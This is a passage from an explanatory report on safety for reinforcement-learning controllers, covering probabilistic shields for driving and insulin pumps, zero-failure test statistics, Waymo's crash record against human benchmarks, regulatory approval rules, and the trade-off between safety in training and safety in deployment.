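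This worst-case approach fails if every action carries some risk. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the lowest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state after each action, usually within a fixed number of steps. It blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices.

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, built a probabilistic shield for a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. The car had to avoid another car and a pedestrian. It could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the researchers calculated the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision:

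$$P(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} P(s',a')$$

The agent could take only actions for which $P$ was above 0.9999.

To make the calculation possible, Bouton and colleagues divided positions into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 metres per second. This gave 204 states for the agent's car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. To reduce the problem's size, they solved it separately for the other car and the pedestrian, and allowed an action only if it was safe in both cases. If no action met this condition, the car braked hard.

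The table shows the results of 10,000 simulated runs of the turn with both the car and the pedestrian. The two learned policies used the same kind of neural network.

| Policy | Collisions | Average steps to complete the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice among the permitted actions | 0.00% | 87 |
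| Reinforcement learning with the shield | 0.00% | 28 |

Even random choices caused no collisions, so the safety came from the shield, while training made the car faster. The shield also prevented collisions throughout training. With the pedestrian alone, the shielded policy was faster than the unshielded one, taking 17 steps instead of 23. Changing the collision penalty could not make the unshielded car as safe and as fast as the shielded one. At the largest penalty tried, the unshielded car did not move.

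The 10,000 runs are good evidence that the shield works in this simulator, but they cannot confirm a crash rate as low as 0.0001. A policy that crashed on average once in 10,000 turns would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 turns without a crash. The simulated road users also followed the rules that the calculation assumed. The other car always gave way to a crossing pedestrian, the agent knew where everyone was heading, and the pedestrian used one of three crosswalks. Real pedestrians do not always use crosswalks, and the woman whom Uber's car killed in Tempe was crossing away from one.

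### An insulin pump with an off switch

Phan and colleagues also tested their shield on a simulated insulin pump, where the only fallback is to turn off the pump. A state is recoverable if glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) with the pump off from then on. Before each dose, the shield uses a model of the patient to check whether the next state would still be recoverable.

In the earlier overdose example, one unit lowered glucose by 40 mg/dL. Suppose glucose is 200 and 1.9 units have yet to act. Another 2 units would bring glucose to $200 - 3.9 \times 40 = 44$, so the shield would block the dose. It would allow 1 unit, which leads to 84. But if each unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 60, the 1-unit dose leads to 26. As with the wet road, the shield calculates correctly but allows a dangerous action because a number in its model is wrong.

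Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network so that it would often need the shield. They then let it keep learning whenever the fallback was in control, with a large penalty for each proposal that would have led to an unrecoverable state. The pump did not carry out these proposals. The shield stepped in during 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In separate tests without the shield, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained one in none.

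This improvement is striking, but the original controller was deliberately poor and all the tests were in a simple simulation. Results were less extreme for a small simulated rover, whose network would have triggered the shield in 100 of 1,000 runs before retraining and 8 of 1,000 after.

Penalising a policy for proposing unrecoverable actions during training seems to make it safer once its shield is removed. In a pendulum task, Phan and colleagues trained some policies with a shield that replaced unrecoverable actions with safe ones, and these policies learned only from the replacements. Without the shield, they proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Policies penalised for proposing such actions proposed none.

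### Small risks that add up

A probabilistic shield can approve every action and still allow too much risk overall. It estimates each action's risk by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. If the agent takes a small risk and nothing goes wrong, the shield may allow the same risk at the next step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of a policy that can exceed its overall risk limit this way even though the shield approves every step. Bouton and colleagues also applied their threshold at each step, so over a 28-step turn the risks could in principle add up to about $28 \times 0.01 = 0.28$ per cent, compared with the intended 0.01 per cent.

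*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) deals with this by setting a risk budget. It trains one policy to earn reward and a second, the backup, to make violations as unlikely as possible. When the first policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the chance of a violation if the agent takes that action and the backup then takes over. If the chance is below an allowance $\epsilon_t$ for that step, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the backup acts.

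Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total chance of a violation stays within $\epsilon$ if the allowances satisfy

$$\sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$$

The proof holds whatever the first policy proposes, so that policy can be a network of any size. But the backup must be safe enough from every starting state, and the estimates must be correct. Dividing a total risk budget of 5 per cent equally over 100 steps would allow 0.05 per cent per step. Goodall and Belardinelli say equal shares are usually too cautious. In practice, they subtract only the risk the agent has just taken and carry the rest of the budget forward.

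If the designers know the probabilities of all outcomes, RECREG calculates the risk exactly, and the guarantee applies from the start of training. Otherwise, it can estimate the risk by counting how often each outcome occurs or by training a separate estimator to predict the risk directly. With either method, the agent may break the rules before the estimates become accurate.

The amount of data that the theory requires for counting is enormous. Each combination of state and action needs a number of visits on the order of

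$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps to look ahead, $\epsilon'$ is the allowed error in the risk, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the chance that the estimate fails. For 1,000 states, four actions, ten steps, an error of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 11 billion visits, leaving aside a constant factor. Such numbers are feasible only in a simulator, and the estimates would then describe the simulator.

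In small test environments, including grid worlds and a simplified Pac-Man, RECREG met the required safety level in almost all cases. Most of the exceptions were in larger environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact version of RECREG with the method from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025). That method gives a strict safety guarantee during training and use if the designers know how safety-related events unfold. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments. Each method fell below the required safety level in one of them, by about the measurement error.

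For harder tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the table of states with a neural network that learns to predict what happens next. In the Atari game Seaquest, this version scored higher than the comparison methods while rarely breaking the rules. The theoretical guarantee applies to this version only if the predictions are accurate enough, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

The 2025 review describes shields for environments with billions of states, so the 23 million combinations in the left-turn problem would no longer be an unusually large number. Designers can often shrink a model further by leaving out details that do not affect safety, such as a drone's destination. Researchers first used shields for learned policies mainly in computer games and have only recently applied them to robots and driving. The review says real applications may need much larger models than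 today's methods can handle.

### Safer assumptions and their price

One way to guard against a wrong model is to assume the worst. A braking shield that always assumed a wet road would be safe on a dry one too, but the car would need 45 metres of clear road ahead at 15 metres per second. In city traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would brake each time. The shield could measure the road's grip and adjust the distance, but its safety would then depend on the accuracy of that measurement. Shields that predict glucose have a similar problem, because their forecasts are less accurate for new patients.

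The review's drone examples show both the benefit and the drawback of caution. In one, the designers assumed that a second drone would try to cause a collision, so the shield could guarantee that there would be none, whatever the second drone did. In another, a drone had to fly between buildings in wind that had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. With these shields, the agent also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield.

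Sometimes no safe action exists, so no shield can meet the requirement. The review's practical advice is to lower the requirement. A company that does this should have to disclose it, because users may take "guarantee" to mean the original level of safety.

As with false glucose readings, caution in the shield does not help if the perception system has misidentified an object.

### When the fallback is unsafe

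Bouton and colleagues could treat hard braking as always safe because their scenario had nothing behind the car. Suppose a second car follows 10 metres behind, also at 15 metres per second, and its driver takes a second to react. If both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the second car needs a gap of 15 metres to avoid a collision. With only 10, it hits the first car while moving about 6 metres per second (13 mph) faster. A shield for real traffic would have to account for the car behind when determining which states are recoverable, and start braking earlier and more gently.

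For a pump, the danger depends on how long the fallback lasts. Only low glucose is defined as unsafe in the shield that Phan and colleagues tested, so the pump could stay off indefinitely and still meet that definition of safety. False pump alarms have already shown how harmful a stopped pump can be. In the older design they build on, the fallback stays in control until a person switches it off. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the network once a simulation predicts that the network will not need the shield within the next ten steps. This limits unnecessary interruptions, but a proof of safety for a pump should also set an upper limit on glucose.

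For a walking robot, which falls without power, the proof would also have to cover the controller that keeps it standing.

### Hazards that nobody specified

Like a cost limit, a guarantee covers only the harms that its designers wrote down. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not prevent harmful behaviour that the user never considered. The rise in high glucose in their experiment was easy to notice and correct with a second constraint because doctors already measure glucose.

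The driving shield's only requirement was to reach the goal without a collision. A car that drove past a stopped school bus would meet this requirement as long as it hit no one. RECREG can enforce rules that depend on what happened earlier, so designers could require a car that has stopped for a school bus to wait until the bus switches off its lights. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and the car has to recognise the bus.

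The calculation by Bouton and colleagues also ends at the first collision, so it leaves out anything the car does afterwards. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco caused further injuries after its collision, so a shield for a car also needs rules for what to do after a crash.

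## How much evidence shows that a deployed controller is safe enough?

A proof about a controller holds only under its assumptions, so developers also need evidence of how often the complete system fails. The simplest evidence is a long run of trials without a failure. A short calculation gives the failure rate that such a run can rule out.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ on each trial, where a trial could be a mile of driving, a simulated turn or a patient. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need enough trials that a controller with a rate of $p$ would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all:

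$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

The 95 per cent figure means that a controller with a failure rate of $p$ or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a controller that has passed is 95 per cent likely to be safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

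The best-known use of the rule is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from RAND, a US research organisation. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death ($3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

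Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars had 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile, a company would need to drive them 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. The same fleet would take about 500 years to drive that far.

The rule also applies to the simulated left turns described earlier, in which a shielded policy completed 10,000 runs without a collision. It puts the upper limit on the collision rate at $3/10{,}000$, or 0.03 per cent, which is three times the 0.01 per cent that the shield was meant to achieve. About 30,000 runs without a collision would have lowered the limit to 0.01 per cent. A simulator can easily produce that many, but the limit would apply only to driving in the simulator.

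None of the 16 hospital patients who received insulin doses recommended by a learned policy had a severe event. The approximation puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk at $3/16$, or 19 per cent. This is slightly too high for so few patients, and solving $(1-p)^{16} = 0.05$ exactly gives 17 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with one patient in six having a severe event within five days. A pump that people wear for years needs much more evidence. To show a rate below one severe event per 100 patient-years, a manufacturer would need about 300 patient-years without one. The trial covered 80 patient-days, or about 0.2 patient-years.

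Dividing a test into smaller units, such as single decisions, does not give testers more independent trials. An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day, but if it misjudges how a patient responds to insulin, the same error will affect its decisions for that patient all day.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

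| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone could not explain so large a gap, even with so few crashes. If we treat the benchmark as exact and extend the zero-failure calculation to three events, the reduction is at least 87 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

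The benchmark uses police crash records and estimated miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The human benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo's crash rate is based on vehicles, so the human rate would look too low if the benchmark counted crashes.

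Police receive no report of about 32 per cent of injury crashes, according to a national estimate, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to compensate. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Other limitations are harder to correct. The data on human driving cannot be adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash is serious, and lists it as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so the count of three could rise.

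The method can also miss a crash that a Waymo car helped to cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Nothing touched the Waymo car, and Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police data do not count vehicles that nothing touched. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours whichever group more often causes crashes by stopping in the wrong place.

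### The fatal crashes

Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. At least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars by June 2026.

The first crash was in San Francisco in January 2025. A car travelling at high speed hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light, according to a summary on the website SegmentFault, and the pile-up killed one person and injured five. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

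The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's report to the regulator, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, its car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. The motorcyclist was thrown into the path of another car and died in hospital. If Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes both, as it should, then two of the three were fatal, and in both another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind.

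In August 2026, after the period the figures cover, a man in Dallas died when a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how little can be concluded from two deaths. In a study of the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets. This is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, but they would still have a 6 per cent chance of being involved in two or fewer. If Waymo's cars were involved in a third before July 2026, the relevant figure is the chance of three or fewer, which is 15 per cent. Waymo's cars are probably involved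 in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers are, but a single crash could change the strength of the evidence.

### Checks from outside the company

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind that human rate, is the most thorough independent check. Its researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Because companies have had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles to decide whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that in 22 per cent of the crashes, such a person would have or might have.

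Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, but its cars had driven few miles there.

The human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis but 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Across all cities, however, the two methods find 81 and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall conclusion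 therefore seems sound, even though the figure for a single city can depend heavily on the benchmark.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo car with nobody in it, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo replies that its airbag figures show a similar reduction, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty.

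Teoh and colleagues also warn that a car is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A stricter test would compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Driverless cars can also be compared with professional drivers. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. They retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62 per cent fewer injury crashes and 87 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's published driverless miles come from other cities, so differences between the cities may explain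 part of this gap.

Individual crash reports give a better idea of what goes wrong. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the crashes where Waymo's software may have made a mistake, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. One car ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. Waymo wrote the crash reports, so their account of who was at fault may be biased in its favour.

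### Miles driven by older software

The zero-failure rule assumes that every trial tests the same system, but Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its frequently updated software. The company pools the miles because dividing them among versions would leave too few for each, and it points out that recent versions account for most of the total.

Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* raised this objection, among others, when Waymo was providing about 50,000 rides a week. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver, and called its claim to be saving lives "hype". The estimate is out of date because Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026 (Waymo, 2026), enough to cover 300 million miles in about 75 weeks. But Koopman's calculation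 also assumed that no update ever adds a defect, and the update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses did add one.

Pooling results across versions can hide a bad one. If one version drove 5 million miles and was as dangerous as a human driver, it would be expected to cause about one serious crash. That would raise Waymo's total from three to four, and the reduction relative to human drivers would fall only from 95 to 93 per cent.

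Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, enough to check some outcomes more often. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over that distance, so a software version as dangerous as human drivers would probably be noticeable within three months. Three months is far too short to assess deaths. Even with no deaths in 50 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average. This kind of check also finds a dangerous version only after it has spent months on public roads.

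Some researchers try to carry evidence over from one version of a controller to the next. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this with conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a degree of confidence in a claim and updates it as evidence arrives. In the conservative form, assessors state only a few beliefs that they can justify, and use the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs.

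A simplified example shows how much engineers' prior confidence affects what they can conclude from the same test record. Suppose a new version is either very safe, with 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or dangerous, with 10. The safe version has a 97 per cent chance of driving 30 million miles without a death, and the dangerous one has a 5 per cent chance. If engineers were 90 per cent sure beforehand that the version was safe, such a record lowers the probability that it is dangerous from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If they were only 50 per cent sure, the probability falls to 5 per cent, more than eight times as high as in the first case.

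Past miles can justify some of that initial confidence if engineers have good reason to think the new version is no worse than the old. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning when the surroundings change but the software stays the same. Safe driving through a city's autumn and winter does not prove that a car will be equally safe there in spring and summer, so the method gives the earlier miles only limited influence.

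Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, notes that most large airliners have had low accident rates. The hard question for a regulator is whether a new type will also have one, or will kill many passengers before engineers find its design faults. Strigini was replying to a complaint that Kalra and Paddock had assumed a fleet of only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover billions of miles within years. That is true, but a company can put that many cars on the road only after someone has decided that they are safe enough.

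### Evidence other than deaths per mile

Testers can reduce the required mileage by counting less severe events, which are more common. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, so the zero-failure rule requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. For an insulin controller, testers could count glucose readings below 54 mg/dL instead of waiting for seizures or deaths.

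Measuring a common event in place of a rare one works only if the common event predicts the rare one. About one in 180 of the human drivers' crashes in the IIHS study was fatal, but Waymo's cars crash differently. They seldom run into the vehicle in front, and other vehicles often hit them from behind at low speed. Their ratio of deaths to crashes could be lower, or a rare software fault at high speed could make it higher. Similarly, an insulin controller could keep glucose in range almost all the time and still give a massive overdose after an unusual gap in the sensor data.

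Engineers can also test in simulation, where they can repeat dangerous situations that a car would rarely meet. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations.

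A system with that crash rate would be very unlikely to drive 1,000 miles without a crash, so a test can expose a bad system quickly. It is much harder to show that a good system has almost no fatal crashes, because simulated drivers, weather and sensor faults may not resemble real ones. Waymo has also recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These crashes all began with human mistakes, so recreating them does not test for mistakes that only software would make.

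Developers can combine these sources in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a learned insulin controller, the main claim might be that severe low glucose will be rarer than a stated rate. The smaller claims could be that:

- a fixed limit prevents any single dose from being dangerous
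- the software detects a failed sensor and switches to programmed rates
- the policy performs well on simulated patients unlike those in its training
- a clinical trial has confirmed the simulator's predictions
- the manufacturer will detect an increase in harm after release

A reviewer can check which claims in a safety case depend on weak evidence or on the same glucose sensor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that test results support a claim about reliability only if they come from the version of the software being deployed. Developers must therefore review the safety case after each update and decide which evidence still applies.

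Waymo assesses each new version in this way before release, then uses its crash record to check whether the process works. However, the developer usually writes the safety case, and it will omit any hazard that nobody thought of. An independent reviewer can help, as can releasing the system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier work in which a company starts with limited use and expands as safe operation accumulates, so that few people are at risk while confidence in the system's safety is still low.

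### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the FDA must authorise an insulin controller before it can be sold. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ in 2019, it created a category for controllers that work with interchangeable pumps and sensors. The rules for this category require clinical data from patients and situations like those the product is meant for. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to collect data after release to find rare harms. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a severe event, the trial can rule out a rate above 1 per cent over its length, but a harm that affects one user in 10,000 will usually appear only once many people use the product.

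A change to a medical device that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new application. Since the end of 2022, US law has also let a manufacturer agree a plan for future changes with the FDA in advance. The manufacturer sets out in the plan what it may change and how it will test the result, and changes that follow the plan need no further application. This could suit a learned controller that its manufacturer retrains on new data, provided the tests are strict enough to detect a policy that has become worse for some patients.

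US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, does not approve driving software before its release. It relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. In June 2025, it raised the threshold for reporting a crash, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. But companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but most other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report miles by month and location, which would also make it easier to see whether an update had made a fleet more dangerous.

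Under United Nations and European Union rules, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it is sold. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. Both regulations define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation also requires the safety criteria to suit the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. The 2022 text suggests, as an example, a limit of one death per 10 million hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years with 100 cars running day and night, so in practice manufacturers also have to rely on other evidence.

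A separate UN regulation, number 156, covers software updates. It requires manufacturers to have a process for determining whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and to go back to the authority if it does. The manufacturer makes that first judgement, which is hard with a learned policy because retraining can change behaviour it wasn't meant to change.

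## Should safety in use come before safety in training?

Approval rules, recalls and crash statistics mostly concern the system a company has released, while research on safe exploration concerns the harm an agent does as it learns. Developers cannot always serve safety in training and safety in use equally, because an agent that avoids danger in training may be less prepared for it later, and money spent on making training safe cannot be spent on testing the final policy.

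### The argument for putting deployment first

The argument has five premises:

- A released policy makes far more decisions than a policy in training.
- It stays in use for years, while training may take days or weeks.
- Fewer people supervise it.
- It affects people who never agreed to take part in an experiment.
- Developers can often train in a simulator, where failures hurt nobody.

A simple formula puts most of these premises together:

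$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions that could hurt someone, $p$ is the probability that a decision causes a failure, and $h$ is the average harm per failure.

Suppose 100,000 people use an insulin pump that makes a decision every five minutes. Each pump makes $288 \times 365 = 105{,}120$ decisions a year, and together they make about 10.5 billion. If one decision in a billion is a fatal error, about ten people die each year. A single patient would have to use the pump for about 9,500 years, on average, before it made such an error, so no ordinary clinical trial would reveal the problem. The same errors in simulated training would kill no one, because no decision reaches a patient.

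The formula doesn't require the errors to be independent, but it doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. If all the pumps run the same network, one fault could affect many patients at once. A 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that kills 1,000 people also gives an average of ten deaths a year, though a regulator might reasonably consider it worse than isolated errors with the same average. A full comparison would also subtract the deaths that the pump prevents.

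The result changes if the training takes place on patients. In the diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues, each policy trained for 5 million simulated steps. If that training took place on real patients and one training decision in about 480,000 were fatal, it would cause as many deaths as a year of use by 100,000 people. A policy that starts with nearly random doses could easily be that dangerous. The number of decisions in use is therefore not enough to justify putting safety in use first. The argument also depends heavily on developers being able to train in a simulator.

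### Supervision and consent

Supervision tends to decrease after release. *AI in self-driving vehicles* (Braisher, 2024), a presentation from a regulator's perspective, defines a self-driving vehicle as one that nobody has to monitor in case immediate intervention is needed, so no human driver is there to correct its mistakes. But a supervisor may also fail during development, as the operator of Uber's test car did in Tempe.

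The Tempe crash also weakens the premise about consent. The woman who died had not agreed to take part in a test of experimental software. Unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians cannot realistically consent to every test car that passes them. This lack of consent is a reason for strict safety wherever the public is exposed, including during training and testing on public roads.

### Researchers who put safe exploration first

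In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that safe exploration should be a critical focus of research. They accepted that most training took place in simulators, where safety concerns are minimal. But they expected developers to start training directly in the real world, because simulators would not capture complex situations such as interactions between people and AI systems. OpenAI's announcement of the test environments, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

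Ray and colleagues recommended judging an algorithm by its final policy's performance, whether that policy meets its cost limits, and the average cost over all of training. The average is included because separate test runs would miss the harm the agent did while exploring. If an agent causes 1,000 collisions during a million training steps and none afterwards, test runs will show no collisions, but its average training cost is one collision per 1,000 steps. Those collisions are a serious objection to training on a real road, but not to training in a simulator.

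*Trial without Error* (2017) is stricter and calls an agent safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action during training. A car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even at the start. The paper acknowledges that simulation could avoid the problem, but considers accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks. Tasks that involve people are the most safety-critical.

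Most of the driving and humanoid projects described earlier have not made the shift that Ray and colleagues expected, and still do the bulk of their training in simulation. The reason for expecting it is still sound, because simulated road users who repeat recorded movements cannot teach a car how people respond to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests a compromise: an agent could learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world. It adds that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary.

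### What the two requirements demand

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey, define the two aims separately. With $J_C$ and $d$ again standing for expected cost and the cost limit, they require

$$\text{safe deployment: } J_C(\pi^*) \le d \qquad\qquad \text{safe exploration: } J_C(\pi_k) \le d \;\text{ for } k = 1,\dots,K$$

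where $\pi^*$ is the policy that training finally produces and $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ are all the policies that the agent uses along the way.

Safe exploration is a stronger requirement than safe deployment only while conditions stay the same. If every policy in training meets the safety limit, so does the last one, which the developers release. But new patients or new cameras can make that policy unsafe, however careful its training was.

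Xu and colleagues ask researchers to pay attention to safety in both training and use. They note that agents learn from failures and that a precise description of the risks is often unavailable, so designers cannot rule out every failure in advance. The survey assumes that the goal is safe deployment unless it states otherwise. This seems to reflect the state of the research more than a judgement about importance, since they describe safe exploration as harder and less studied.

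### A test for the decision to deploy

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) argue that established methods for safe reinforcement learning address safety in training but "assume deployment", leaving operators with no principled way to decide whether to use the trained policy. Their test is applied after training and works however the policy was trained.

The operator first specifies the conditions that the policy must handle, the highest acceptable probability of failure (5 per cent by default) and a fallback controller. The software estimates the policy's failure probability $\hat{p}$ and adds a correction $q$, based on how far it underestimated the risk of other policies. It then recommends one of three decisions:

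| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| $\hat{p} + q$ is at most 5% | Deploy the policy |
| $\hat{p}$ is above 5% | Reject the policy |
| $\hat{p}$ is at most 5%, but $\hat{p} + q$ is above it | Abstain and use the fallback controller |

When the estimate is 2 per cent, the policy goes into use with a correction of 2 points, but the fallback controller runs the process instead if the correction is 4 points.

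Jang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, at most 10 per cent of the policies assessed will be both unsafe and approved. The unsafe share of approved policies can be higher, up to 20 per cent if the test approves only half of all policies. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. These limits are far too loose for an insulin pump, but the option to abstain would be useful there too, provided the fallback is safe.

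### Learning to handle danger

An agent that never encounters unsafe states in training may not learn how to recover from them. Suppose an insulin policy trains with a safeguard that always keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL. In use, a faulty sensor or a missed meal lets the patient's glucose fall to 55. The policy still outputs a dose, but training never corrected its behaviour at that level.

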